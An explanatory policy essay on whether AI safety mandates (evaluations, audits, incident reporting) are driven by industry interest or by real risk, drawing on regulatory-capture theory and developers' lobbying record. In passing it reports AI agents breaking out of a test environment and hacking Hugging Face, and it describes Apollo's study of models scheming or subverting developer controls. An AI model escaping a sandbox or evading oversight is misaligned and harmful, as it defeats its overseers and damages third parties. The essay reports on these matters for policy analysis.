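# Industry influence on the demand for AI safety regulation and mandatory evaluations

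## Who would run mandatory AI safety checks, and who is asking for them?

AI safety regulation consists of laws and proposed laws that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many current proposals rely on one or more of three safety instruments. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a company's safety practices meet a stated standard. Incident reporting means telling an authority or the public when a system has caused harm or nearly did. A mandate is a law that makes any of these compulsory. Mandates create work for the companies that build models, which have to give outsiders access, and for the testers and auditors who do the checking. Both groups also take part in the debate over whether to adopt mandates. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the demand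 for mandates these groups create, and how much AI's actual and possible harms would have created without them.

By the autumn of 2026, outside checks of some kind had support from nearly every side. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, asked every leading developer to do likewise. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that includes outside audits, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Also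 in September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint call for independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. OpenAI also endorsed a federal plan for compulsory outside reviews, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

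These endorsements cover different kinds of checks. The accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, sets up no common government-appointed auditor. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the government itself to examine models. He argued in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Someone who favours "independent checks" may therefore mean a contract between two private bodies or an inspection by the National Security Agency.

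### What the three instruments involve

In a pre-deployment evaluation by outsiders, the developer first gives them an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model that the public cannot use yet. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, in 2025, outside teams tested the model's ability to do long tasks unsupervised, plan laboratory work and hack, as well as its tendency to deceive. One of them was METR, a research nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own. OpenAI could use the results in its own safety assessment, and METR's report was public.

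Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test a closed model before its release, unless a law gives them a right to access it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations since March 2023, twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download.

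*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit therefore covers more than the model, and the auditor needs deep access to non-public information. The word can also refer to two separate jobs, checking whether a company follows its own safety plan and judging whether the plan is any good. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have an auditor check compliance with the plan and an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body, judge the plan's adequacy.

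OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research shows what an audit might look like in practice. Apollo studies scheming, an AI model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate

- whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls
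- whether tests can provoke such subversion
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally
- whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo must leave out anything it learns only from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI also chooses which employees the assessors may speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company told NPR assessors can ask to talk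 to others. The public will therefore see an edited account. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give the full report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The pilot also doesn't meet their definition, because Apollo will test claims about OpenAI's models without an agreed outside standard.

A developer's staff are usually the first to know that something has gone wrong, so incident reporting starts with them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a playbook for public reporting that OpenAI offered in September 2026, when it disclosed six new incidents. Under this voluntary scheme, the developer reports what happened, third-party auditors come in for the more complex cases, and the public sees what the developer publishes. The FRONTIER Act would require reports to go to a federal under secretary and to any state attorney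 general who opts in, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Mandatory reporting could make a large difference. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, counts 80 incidents. His count and OpenAI's may well use different periods and definitions, and outsiders can't easily reconcile them.

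### Developers, evaluators and everyone else

The phrase "the firms that would run the instruments" conflates two groups with different stakes. For the developer that builds the model, a mandate takes staff time and computing power, may delay a release, and exposes things the company would rather keep private. The developer may also run part of the check itself. Two of the four layers in the White House accord are a company's own technical controls and its own oversight team. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, stating that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, but the claim is nearly true for closed models.

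Evaluators are outside bodies, for-profit or nonprofit, that test models or audit developers. A mandate could bring them money, access or standing, in a mix that varies considerably between evaluators. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will use its own software to help OpenAI's researchers debug models during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Even unpaid evaluators may worry about losing developers' goodwill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in the Jefferson Public Radio story that evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they hope the companies will invite them back.

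Several other groups have a stake. Accountancy and consulting firms already sell similar checks to other industries, and the contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, according to Curi. Insurers need to know whether a developer's safeguards exist before they price a policy, and two people from the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Policy nonprofits design the schemes. A writer from one of them, Fathom, claims in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* to have developed the IVO model with colleagues at the nonprofit.

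Governments can also run the checks. Third Way, a think tank that wants compulsory vetting before release, considers both licensed private verifiers and CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, for the job. The Trump administration already intervened in model releases in June 2026, when it effectively restricted the deployment of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

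The table sets out the usual position for each instrument when private bodies do the work.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who gains | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | The developer, in access, staff time and sometimes fees; donors, where the evaluator takes no fee | Evaluators; a developer that can cite a good result; users, if the test finds a danger in time | The developer holds the model; the evaluator sees what the developer opens to it |
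| Third-party audit | Usually the developer, under contract | Evaluators, accountancy and consulting firms; insurers; a developer with a good report; the public, if the audit is sound | The developer; the auditor, within agreed limits; the public gets an edited report |
| Incident reporting | The developer, in staff time and reputation; the authority that handles the reports | The public, authorities and other developers; evaluators, where they investigate | The developer alone, until it reports |

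The developer is listed first in every row of the last column. It pays for much of the scrutiny and controls most of the material to be scrutinised, so changing who pays the auditor would address only half of the auditor's dependence on the developer. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has proposed one such change, in which companies and governments would pool the money. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

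These are the main laws and bills in the American debate, with the European law that serves as a comparison:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, brought to the House in July 2026, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records.
- The Great American AI Act, another proposal from Obernolte and Trahan.
- The American AI Security Act, the bill that Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026.
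- A 2025 bill for a federal testing programme at the Department of Energy, which Biometric Update covered.
- Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill, the subject of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.
- California's two laws of September 2026, on standards for IVOs and on a registry of evaluators. An Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, a bill on IVOs, is on the site of the California State Assembly.
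- The European Union's AI Act, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares with several American state bills.

### Industry-made and problem-driven demand

Support for a mandate is *industry-made demand* if it would not exist without the efforts of those who gain from the mandate, whether they lobby, draft bills, publish research or pay others to do so. It is *problem-driven demand* if harms or credible risks would produce it without those efforts. An advocate's interest in a mandate does not show whether the problem is real. It also does not show which kind of demand the support is, because people can profit from a rule that the public would have wanted anyway.

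Who is asking can also depend on whether the question is about a general aim or a specific way to achieve it. Roughly three out of four Californians in a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026 wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. We can infer little from this about whether they would prefer testing by licensed private verifiers, the arrangement Fathom promotes, or by a government laboratory.

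Apollo's case for deeper access reflects both kinds of demand. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, some of them running on unreleased models, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that a test of the final checkpoint, shortly before release, could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators therefore need the same access as employees. Seven weeks later Apollo announced its place inside OpenAI. Apollo plainly had an interest in the conclusion, but its main premise, that a check at release comes too late for a model that does damage before then, still seems right.

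The dates don't settle whether developers would have offered this kind of access without the evaluators' efforts. Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges after the break-in and before Apollo's post, which suggests that the incident was a large part of the reason. But in January 2025, a year and a half before the attack, METR had made a similar case against relying on tests run just before release. It could have argued this early either to win business or because it saw the risk coming. The break-in would probably have led to calls for some outside scrutiny of OpenAI even if no evaluator had ever asked for it. The case for private evaluators in particular is weaker, since a government team with the same access would meet Apollo's objection about timing just as well.

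## Why would a company want a safety rule?

Apollo stood to gain work from the deeper access it argued for. A developer's reasons for wanting a mandate are harder to see, since it would pay most of the bill and have to open its systems to outsiders. Yet businesses do sometimes want rules that cost them money. In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled his surprise that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the costly ones. There are several explanations for this, and they imply different behaviour by the companies.

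### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something an industry buys from politicians. Stigler names four ways an industry can profit from the state's power to coerce, which companies lack: cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products (butter producers would like to hold back margarine) and government price fixing. He expected most industries to prefer barriers to entry over a subsidy, because a subsidy would soon attract newcomers who would take a share of it. American oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

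Stigler argues that voters put up with such a bad bargain because each of them loses only a little, and learning about the rule would take more time than the loss is worth. The few companies that benefit each gain a lot, so it's worth their while to pay for campaigns and lobbyists. A politician who turns the industry down makes a determined enemy and wins few votes. The industry can succeed only if it keeps outsiders from sharing the benefit and the losers are too scattered to organise. It also has to get its own members to share the cost of lobbying, which Stigler guessed was easier with fewer companies.

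Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to road haulage. States allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the railways' average haul was longer (trucks competed mainly on short hauls) and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between 48 states. The first two reflect private interests, but the third at least partly reflects a public concern, because heavy trucks damage poor roads. So even in Stigler's own example, both industry pressure and a real problem seem to have shaped the limits.

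Texas and Louisiana provide a clearer case. Both states let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Concern for the roads can't explain that difference. The equivalent in AI law would be a duty that depended on whose business a developer threatened, regardless of how dangerous its models were.

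Stigler also studied occupational licensing. Auditors might want licensing because it keeps unlicensed competitors out, but Stigler thought a small occupation would struggle to get a licensing law if it worked for a single industry with few employers, who could easily unite against it. AI evaluators fit that description fairly well. His statistics on licensing were weak, as he admitted, and over half of the estimated effects were not significant. If he was right, though, evaluators could hardly get a costly mandate past united opposition from developers, so where one passes, either some developers accepted it or public pressure overcame their opposition.

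People now usually call Stigler's subject regulatory capture, which means that an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that he never used the phrase in the article. He claimed that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", which a later essay in ProMarket considers an overclaim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which rules that do good on balance can still favour large companies. For example, companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which takes a lot of money and paperwork that established firms can handle far better than small ones. Peltzman's version suits AI mandates better than Stigler's because it allows for an audit rule that makes models safer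 and also protects the largest developers.

### Raising rivals' costs

A large company may tolerate a rule's effect on small competitors, or it may want the rule for that reason. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) worked out when a company profits from increasing its competitors' costs. They compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company cuts its prices to drive others out of the market, losing money at first and hoping to recover it later. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if the rivals stay in business. They mention mandatory product standards as a possible method, because a standard may exclude rivals and cost the dominant company almost nothing.

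In their model, a dominant company sets the price and a fringe of small competitors follows it. Suppose a rule raises everyone's costs. The dominant company gains if

Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in the price at which it can sell its original output and ΔAC is the rise in its own average cost. The price rise depends on the competitors' marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. If that goes up by ΔMC, the price goes up by w × ΔMC, where w lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if customers buy the same amount at any price, and 0 if they would all leave at the slightest increase. Say that the rule adds $2 a unit to the competitors' costs and 50 cents to the dominant company's, and that w is one half. The price rises by $1, so the dominant company makes an extra 50 cents on each unit.

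These costs grow with sales. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on such costs. The cost of an audit is mostly fixed. It doesn't make serving another customer more expensive, so a small developer that can pay for the audit and stay in business has no particular reason to raise its prices. The large developer benefits only if the cost drives small competitors out of the market or deters new ones, a possibility that Salop and Scheffman also considered.

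Some invented numbers show how this could work. Every developer has to buy an audit that costs $5 million a year.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $25 million |
| Annual profit before the audit | $4 billion | $4 million |
| Cost of the audit | $5 million | $5 million |
| Audit as a share of revenue | 0.025% | 20% |
| Annual result after the audit | $3.995 billion profit | $1 million loss |

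The small developer closes. If all its customers move to the large one, and 30 cents of each extra dollar in sales is profit, the large developer gains $7.5 million, pays $5 million for its own audit, and ends up $2.5 million ahead. If half of the customers go elsewhere, perhaps to another large developer or to a model they can download for free, it gains only $3.75 million and ends up $1.25 million behind. But if twenty such small developers closed, even half of their customers would bring in $75 million in profit for the same $5 million audit. The motive therefore depends on the audit's cost, how much business small competitors have, and who would pick up that business.

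Now suppose the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. The small developer pays nothing and stays open. The large one still pays its $5 million but gains no customers, so it no longer has this reason to support the law. A developer with revenue of exactly $500 million would still spend 1% of it on the audit, forty times the large developer's share. A threshold set in computing power could also apply to a company with little revenue, so the details of thresholds in actual laws matter.

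An exemption for small developers doesn't stop large ones from using a rule against each other. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that dominant technology companies promote standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that competitors with different designs will struggle to comply. Dickinson is sceptical of nearly all technology-specific legislation, and his source for this point is a study of dominant platforms in general. But the tactic would take little extra work for a developer that already did the required tests. He also cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI recommended that the US government ban models from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek, a much more direct way to hurt a rival than an audit rule.

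There is some reason to doubt that large developers want new mandates mainly as barriers to competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because industry could capture it even without corruption, but it also observes that large technology companies have often used existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones. If a developer wanted a mandate to burden its competitors, we would expect it to oppose exemptions for small companies and favour tests it already runs, and we would expect those competitors to complain.

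### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants to burden its rivals can hardly say so in public. Yandle noticed that it may not have to, because somebody else will make a better case for the rule. His example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because people who couldn't buy alcohol legally on Sunday would buy it from them. Politicians could say they were acting for the Baptists.

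Yandle thought such alliances did best where public concern was widespread, as it was about alcohol. The bootleggers' profits were not evidence for or against the Baptists' view of drink. The R Street Institute, a think tank, applies the theory to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists, under the heading "AI Technopanics". The heading implies that the fears are exaggerated, but the theory applies equally to justified fears, as long as enough people take them seriously.

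Regulators also have their own preferences. Yandle came to believe that they try to minimise their own trouble, whether it comes from mistakes, enforcement or annoyed legislators. They therefore like simple rules that apply to everyone. An inspector can enforce a Sunday closing law by trying the door. Similarly, a regulator can check that a developer has bought an audit much more easily than it can find out whether the developer's models are safe. A rule that requires a procedure may therefore suit officials, developers and evaluators all at once, even if it does little for safety.

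Bootleggers, who profit from a rule, and Baptists, who favor it on principle, support the same bill but should disagree about amendments that would keep the protection and remove the profit. For AI, one such amendment would have a government laboratory do audits for free. Someone who cares only about safety should accept this if the laboratory is competent, while someone who wants to sell audits has a reason to object. An objection doesn't prove a profit motive, though, because a sincere advocate may also have doubts about the laboratory.

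Yandle later called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). It is hard to apply to AI partly because one person can be both a bootlegger and a Baptist. An evaluator may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also work for an organisation that would grow if evaluations became mandatory.

### When people's work depends on one instrument

Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons describe such people better in *Instrument constituencies and the supply side of policy innovation* (2014). They studied emissions trading, in which a government limits total pollution and lets companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Its advocates made functional promises about what the policy instrument would do for the public, and structural promises about the new positions it would create for the people involved. A permit market needs people to design it, broker the trades and check companies' emissions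 reports. Voß and Simons call the people and practices that grow up around an instrument its constituency, which keeps the instrument going and gets work from it.

People who make a living from a policy instrument also have a reason to extend it to new areas. The United States adopted emissions trading for sulphur dioxide in 1990, and the European Union began using it for carbon dioxide in 2005, so people who had gained expertise with one pollutant could offer their skills for another. An instrument that provides people with a living can also work, and sulphur dioxide emissions did fall under the American scheme.

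Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett took up the idea in *How Solutions Chase Problems* (2016). Members of an instrument constituency already have a solution and look for problems to attach it to, although we tend to assume that people start with the problem. They can do this honestly, since someone who has spent years learning to test AI models will probably think of tests first when something goes wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, Apollo asked for deeper access for evaluators. A specialist in computer security might have started with a stronger test environment.

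Stigler's theory requires an industry that profits from regulation. An instrument constituency can also include academics, officials and nonprofit staff, who gain grants, influence or a career. It forms where people have specialised skills that are hard to use elsewhere. We can recognise one by its members' loyalty to the instrument. They propose the same procedure for quite different problems, and when it fails they ask for a deeper or more frequent version. A deeper version is sometimes the right answer, so the more telling sign is their lack of interest in alternatives that would do the same job but rely on different people.

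### When the seller also advises the buyer

Health economists have studied a related problem, in which the person who sells a service also advises the customer on how much of it to buy. Robert Evans set out the idea in *Supplier-Induced Demand* (1974). A patient usually can't judge whether a second scan or another appointment is necessary, so the doctor decides on the patient's behalf and then provides the service. If more doctors move to a town where people are no sicker than before, those who lose patients can recommend more treatment to the patients they still have. Demand then rises along with supply, whereas in an ordinary market the extra competition would push prices down. Conscience and reputation limit how far doctors go, and economists still dispute the size of the effect.

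Legislators can't judge how much testing a new model needs, so they ask the evaluators who would do the testing, much as patients ask doctors how much treatment they need. The evaluators may also find new risks as they work and recommend more tests. An outsider would have difficulty telling whether those tests were necessary or merely good for the evaluators' business.

But the developer usually pays for the tests, not the legislators. The developer also knows more about its own model than the evaluator does, and can hire experts and lobbyists to dispute the evaluator's advice, which few patients could do. And an evaluator who wants a mandate has to convince a legislature, while a doctor can create demand one appointment at a time. The comparison with doctors therefore works best where evaluators help write a law or a technical standard and nobody with equal knowledge checks their advice.

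Another difference is that evaluators want developers to invite them back, as Bauer-Kahan heard. An evaluator might therefore publicly argue for many mandatory audits but ask few awkward questions in each. METR works unpaid, so extra tests would bring it access and perhaps influence, but would also use up its donors' money.

If evaluators create demand in this way, the amount of testing they recommend should grow with the number of evaluators looking for work, even when the risks stay the same. They should also recommend more testing than equally knowledgeable people who wouldn't be doing the tests.

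### Motives that need no harm to rivals

A developer can gain from a mandate without its competitors losing anything, for example when one national rule replaces many state rules. If ten states each required a separate audit at $5 million, replacing them with one federal audit at the same price would save the developer $45 million a year. The developer might then support a federal mandate that it would have opposed if no state had acted. The saving depends on preemption, which means that the federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A developer with this motive should lose interest in the federal bill if Congress removes the preemption clause.

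A company might also want a safety rule if passing an audit gave it some protection from liability in court. A developer that expected to pay $20 million a year in damages would willingly spend $5 million on an audit that halved that sum. It would also want the audit to be easy to pass, so we should look at how strict a standard it would accept in exchange for the protection.

A third reason is customers' trust. A hospital or a bank can't easily tell which developer's models are safe, so a careful developer may want an outsider to confirm that its own are. That explains why it would buy an audit, but not by itself why it would want every other developer to be forced to have one. A mandate helps the careful developer if customers can't tell a serious voluntary audit from a worthless one, or if an accident at one company would scare customers away from all of them.

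A company may also support a mild rule to prevent a harsher one. Sarah Myers West, in AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, points to the qualifiers in OpenAI's calls for regulation. She argues that a company that asks for rules only on models above some threshold leaves out everything it already sells. Whether she is right about a particular proposal depends on where the threshold is. Her point complicates the example of the $5 million audit, because a threshold that protects small developers from a rule can also protect the company that proposed it.

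In Dickinson's account, industry influenced the content of California's 2018 privacy law without creating the demand for it. A wealthy property developer paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and lawmakers expected voters to approve it. To prevent the vote, they rushed through their own law, which included language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the requirements. A study of who asked for the law would therefore miss most of the industry's influence.

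### The competitors' commitment problem

Sometimes a company would like to take a precaution but can't afford to do so alone. Suppose two developers are each about to release a model, and thorough testing would cost each of them $10 million. If only one tests, it releases late and loses $30 million in profit to the other. An accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so every untested model costs each company an expected $15 million. These numbers, also invented, give the following results for one of the two companies.

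| | The rival tests | The rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | −$10 million | −$55 million |
| The company doesn't test | +$15 million | −$30 million |

Each company is better off skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so neither tests and each loses $30 million. Promising each other to test wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise. A mandate that binds both cuts each company's loss to $10 million, so each is $20 million better off with the rule than without it.

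This motive is both self-interested and problem-driven, because the companies want the rule only to reduce their own losses from a real risk. If untested models brought no expected loss, skipping the tests would cost the two companies nothing, while a mandate would still cost each of them $10 million, so neither would want it. In this example, they support the rule only if each untested model brings an expected loss of more than $5 million to each company. The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the industry, so the public may need the rule even when the companies don't want it.

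*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result with a more elaborate model, in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both. A suitable standard for both acts as a commitment device and makes the system safer and better at its job than it would be without regulation. A weak standard for the specialist alone can make the system less safe. A developer with a commitment problem should therefore ask for a rule that covers itself, and one that wants to regulate only its customers' uses of AI may have some other motive.

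A developer that has neglected safety can also use the commitment problem as an excuse, claiming that competition left it no choice. This claim is more credible if the developer has offered to take the precaution as soon as its main rivals do, and if it accepts an enforceable rule. In the example, a foreign developer outside the law could release an untested model and take sales from both companies, and the mandate might then leave them worse off. A developer that wants a mandate to solve the commitment problem should therefore want international rules too, and it should care far more about its largest rivals than about small ones that pose little danger.

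### How exposed is AI to capture?

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), as Dickinson summarises it, argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Each of these makes one of the mechanisms above easier. A few rich companies can organise more easily than Stigler's scattered industries. Officials need advice because the technology changes fast and they know too little about it. Dickinson adds that even an official who understands the technology won't know how companies use it from day to day. The people who do know mostly work for the developers.

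Metcalf's argument deserves weight even from someone convinced that AI is dangerous. A real danger makes it easier to pass a bad rule, because opponents of the rule look as if they don't care about the danger. We can use his three conditions to judge how easily capture could happen, but we need other evidence to know whether it has. We also can't use them to predict which way capture would go, because developers could use their money and inside knowledge to get a burdensome mandate, a weak one or none at all.

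The argument also counts in favor of mandates, because developers' advantage in knowledge is one of the main reasons to want outside evaluation. An independent evaluator could give officials a second source of advice. But if the evaluator depends on developers for access, or on a mandate for work, it will also have an interest that officials need to take into account.

The table below lists what we should see if each mechanism is at work and what would make that mechanism less likely. Several mechanisms can operate in the same company at once.

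| Mechanism | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated gains, dispersed costs | A few companies ask for the rule and gain from it; legal distinctions follow their commercial interests | The companies that pay are organised and oppose the rule, and it passes anyway |
| Raising rivals' costs | Large developers resist exemptions for small ones and favour tests they already run | Large developers support a threshold that spares small rivals |
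| Bootleggers and Baptists | Moral and commercial advocates back the same text, then split over amendments that remove the profit | Commercial advocates accept those amendments |
| Instrument constituency | The same people offer one instrument for many problems and ask for more of it when it fails | They support alternatives that would give the work to others |
| Supplier-induced demand | Recommended testing grows with evaluators' spare capacity while the risk stays the same | Equally informed people with no stake recommend as much |
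| One national rule | Support depends on preemption | Support continues without preemption |
| Protection from liability | Support depends on legal protection, together with an audit that is easy to pass | The developer accepts a strict audit with no protection |
| Customers' trust | Developers advertise their audits and want customers to be able to compare them | Developers want audit results kept secret |
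| Heading off a stricter rule | Support appears when a harsher proposal looks likely to pass | Support came first, or continues after the harsher proposal fails |
| Competitors' commitment problem | The developer asks for enforceable rules on itself and its main rivals, at home and abroad | The developer wants to exempt itself, or would support the rule even if it saw no risk |

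## What have AI developers lobbied for and against?

Each of these mechanisms predicts something about what developers will ask for, and many of their requests are public. On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should consider licensing and testing AI models above a capability threshold. OpenAI had earlier made a very different request in Europe. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), in TIME, describes a paper that the company sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, a view that would have spared the company some of the AI Act's heaviest duties. The two requests are compatible, since Altman was talking mainly about more powerful models and the paper was about products already on sale. They also fit Myers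 West's complaint that a company can call for rules that exclude what it already sells.

### From licences to audits

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and report incidents. OpenAI opposed it in a letter that August, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Google, Meta, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, also opposed the bill.

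In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Its main requests would have weakened enforcement by ruling out penalties before any harm had occurred and dropping plans for a new state agency to oversee developers. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of the changes. In August, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

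OpenAI proposed federal licensing and then opposed a state law with lighter duties. It may have preferred one national rule, or it may have preferred rules that were unlikely to pass, since Congress had no comparable bill close to a vote. Anthropic's letter is evidence against the idea that it wanted the heaviest possible burden on its competitors, because the changes it asked for made the bill easier on everyone.

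In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but did not require audits. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had joined certain federal or European arrangements, and Meta called the law a positive step after it passed. In December New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it while asking for a federal law.

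The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that by June 2026, OpenAI thought AI should be regulated solely at the federal level, while Anthropic wanted stricter rules and supported efforts by states like California and New York. "Solely" is probably too strong, since CBS News reports that OpenAI has also backed state legislation. OpenAI seems to prefer a national law and to accept some state laws in the meantime.

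Trade groups can oppose bills that their members would rather not oppose publicly. CCIA, whose members have included Google and Meta, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026. It asked the governor to veto the bill in May, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA wants federal preemption of state AI laws, which its chief economist estimates would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and this argument about growth doesn't address whether the state laws prevent harm.

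AI companies had already tried to persuade Congress to bar the states from regulating AI, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote and the outcome in Connecticut fit poorly with the simple form of Stigler's theory, because the companies that would bear the costs of regulation were organised and had money, but still lost.

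In 2026 OpenAI first backed a voluntary federal scheme. According to the Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence, it worked with the White House on an executive order of 2 June that lets developers give the government their models for up to 30 days of cybersecurity evaluation before release. In late July, as the administration was finishing its framework for evaluating the most advanced models, The Information (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had formed an alliance in Washington despite their leaders' dislike of each other. Competitors might form such an alliance because they want the same rule to bind both of them, or because they want to soften a rule that neither wants.

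OpenAI changed its position in September. On the 9th, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements. According to CBS News, he then told lawmakers that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's provision for independent audits, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind. That support extends to the bill's more demanding check of whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. A spokesperson confirmed Lehane's remarks but said OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill, which would also require developers to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents.

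OpenAI published its voluntary playbook for incident reports in the same month. A company might publish such a scheme to show legislators that a reporting duty is workable, or to persuade them that they don't need one. Compliance would also be cheap for the company if Congress later copied the scheme into law, which is the tactic Dickinson described. OpenAI's support for compulsory audits is little evidence of which motive it had, because the audit provision and the reporting duty are separate parts of the bill. Its response to a legal deadline for reports, and to an official recipient who can ask for more information, would be better evidence.

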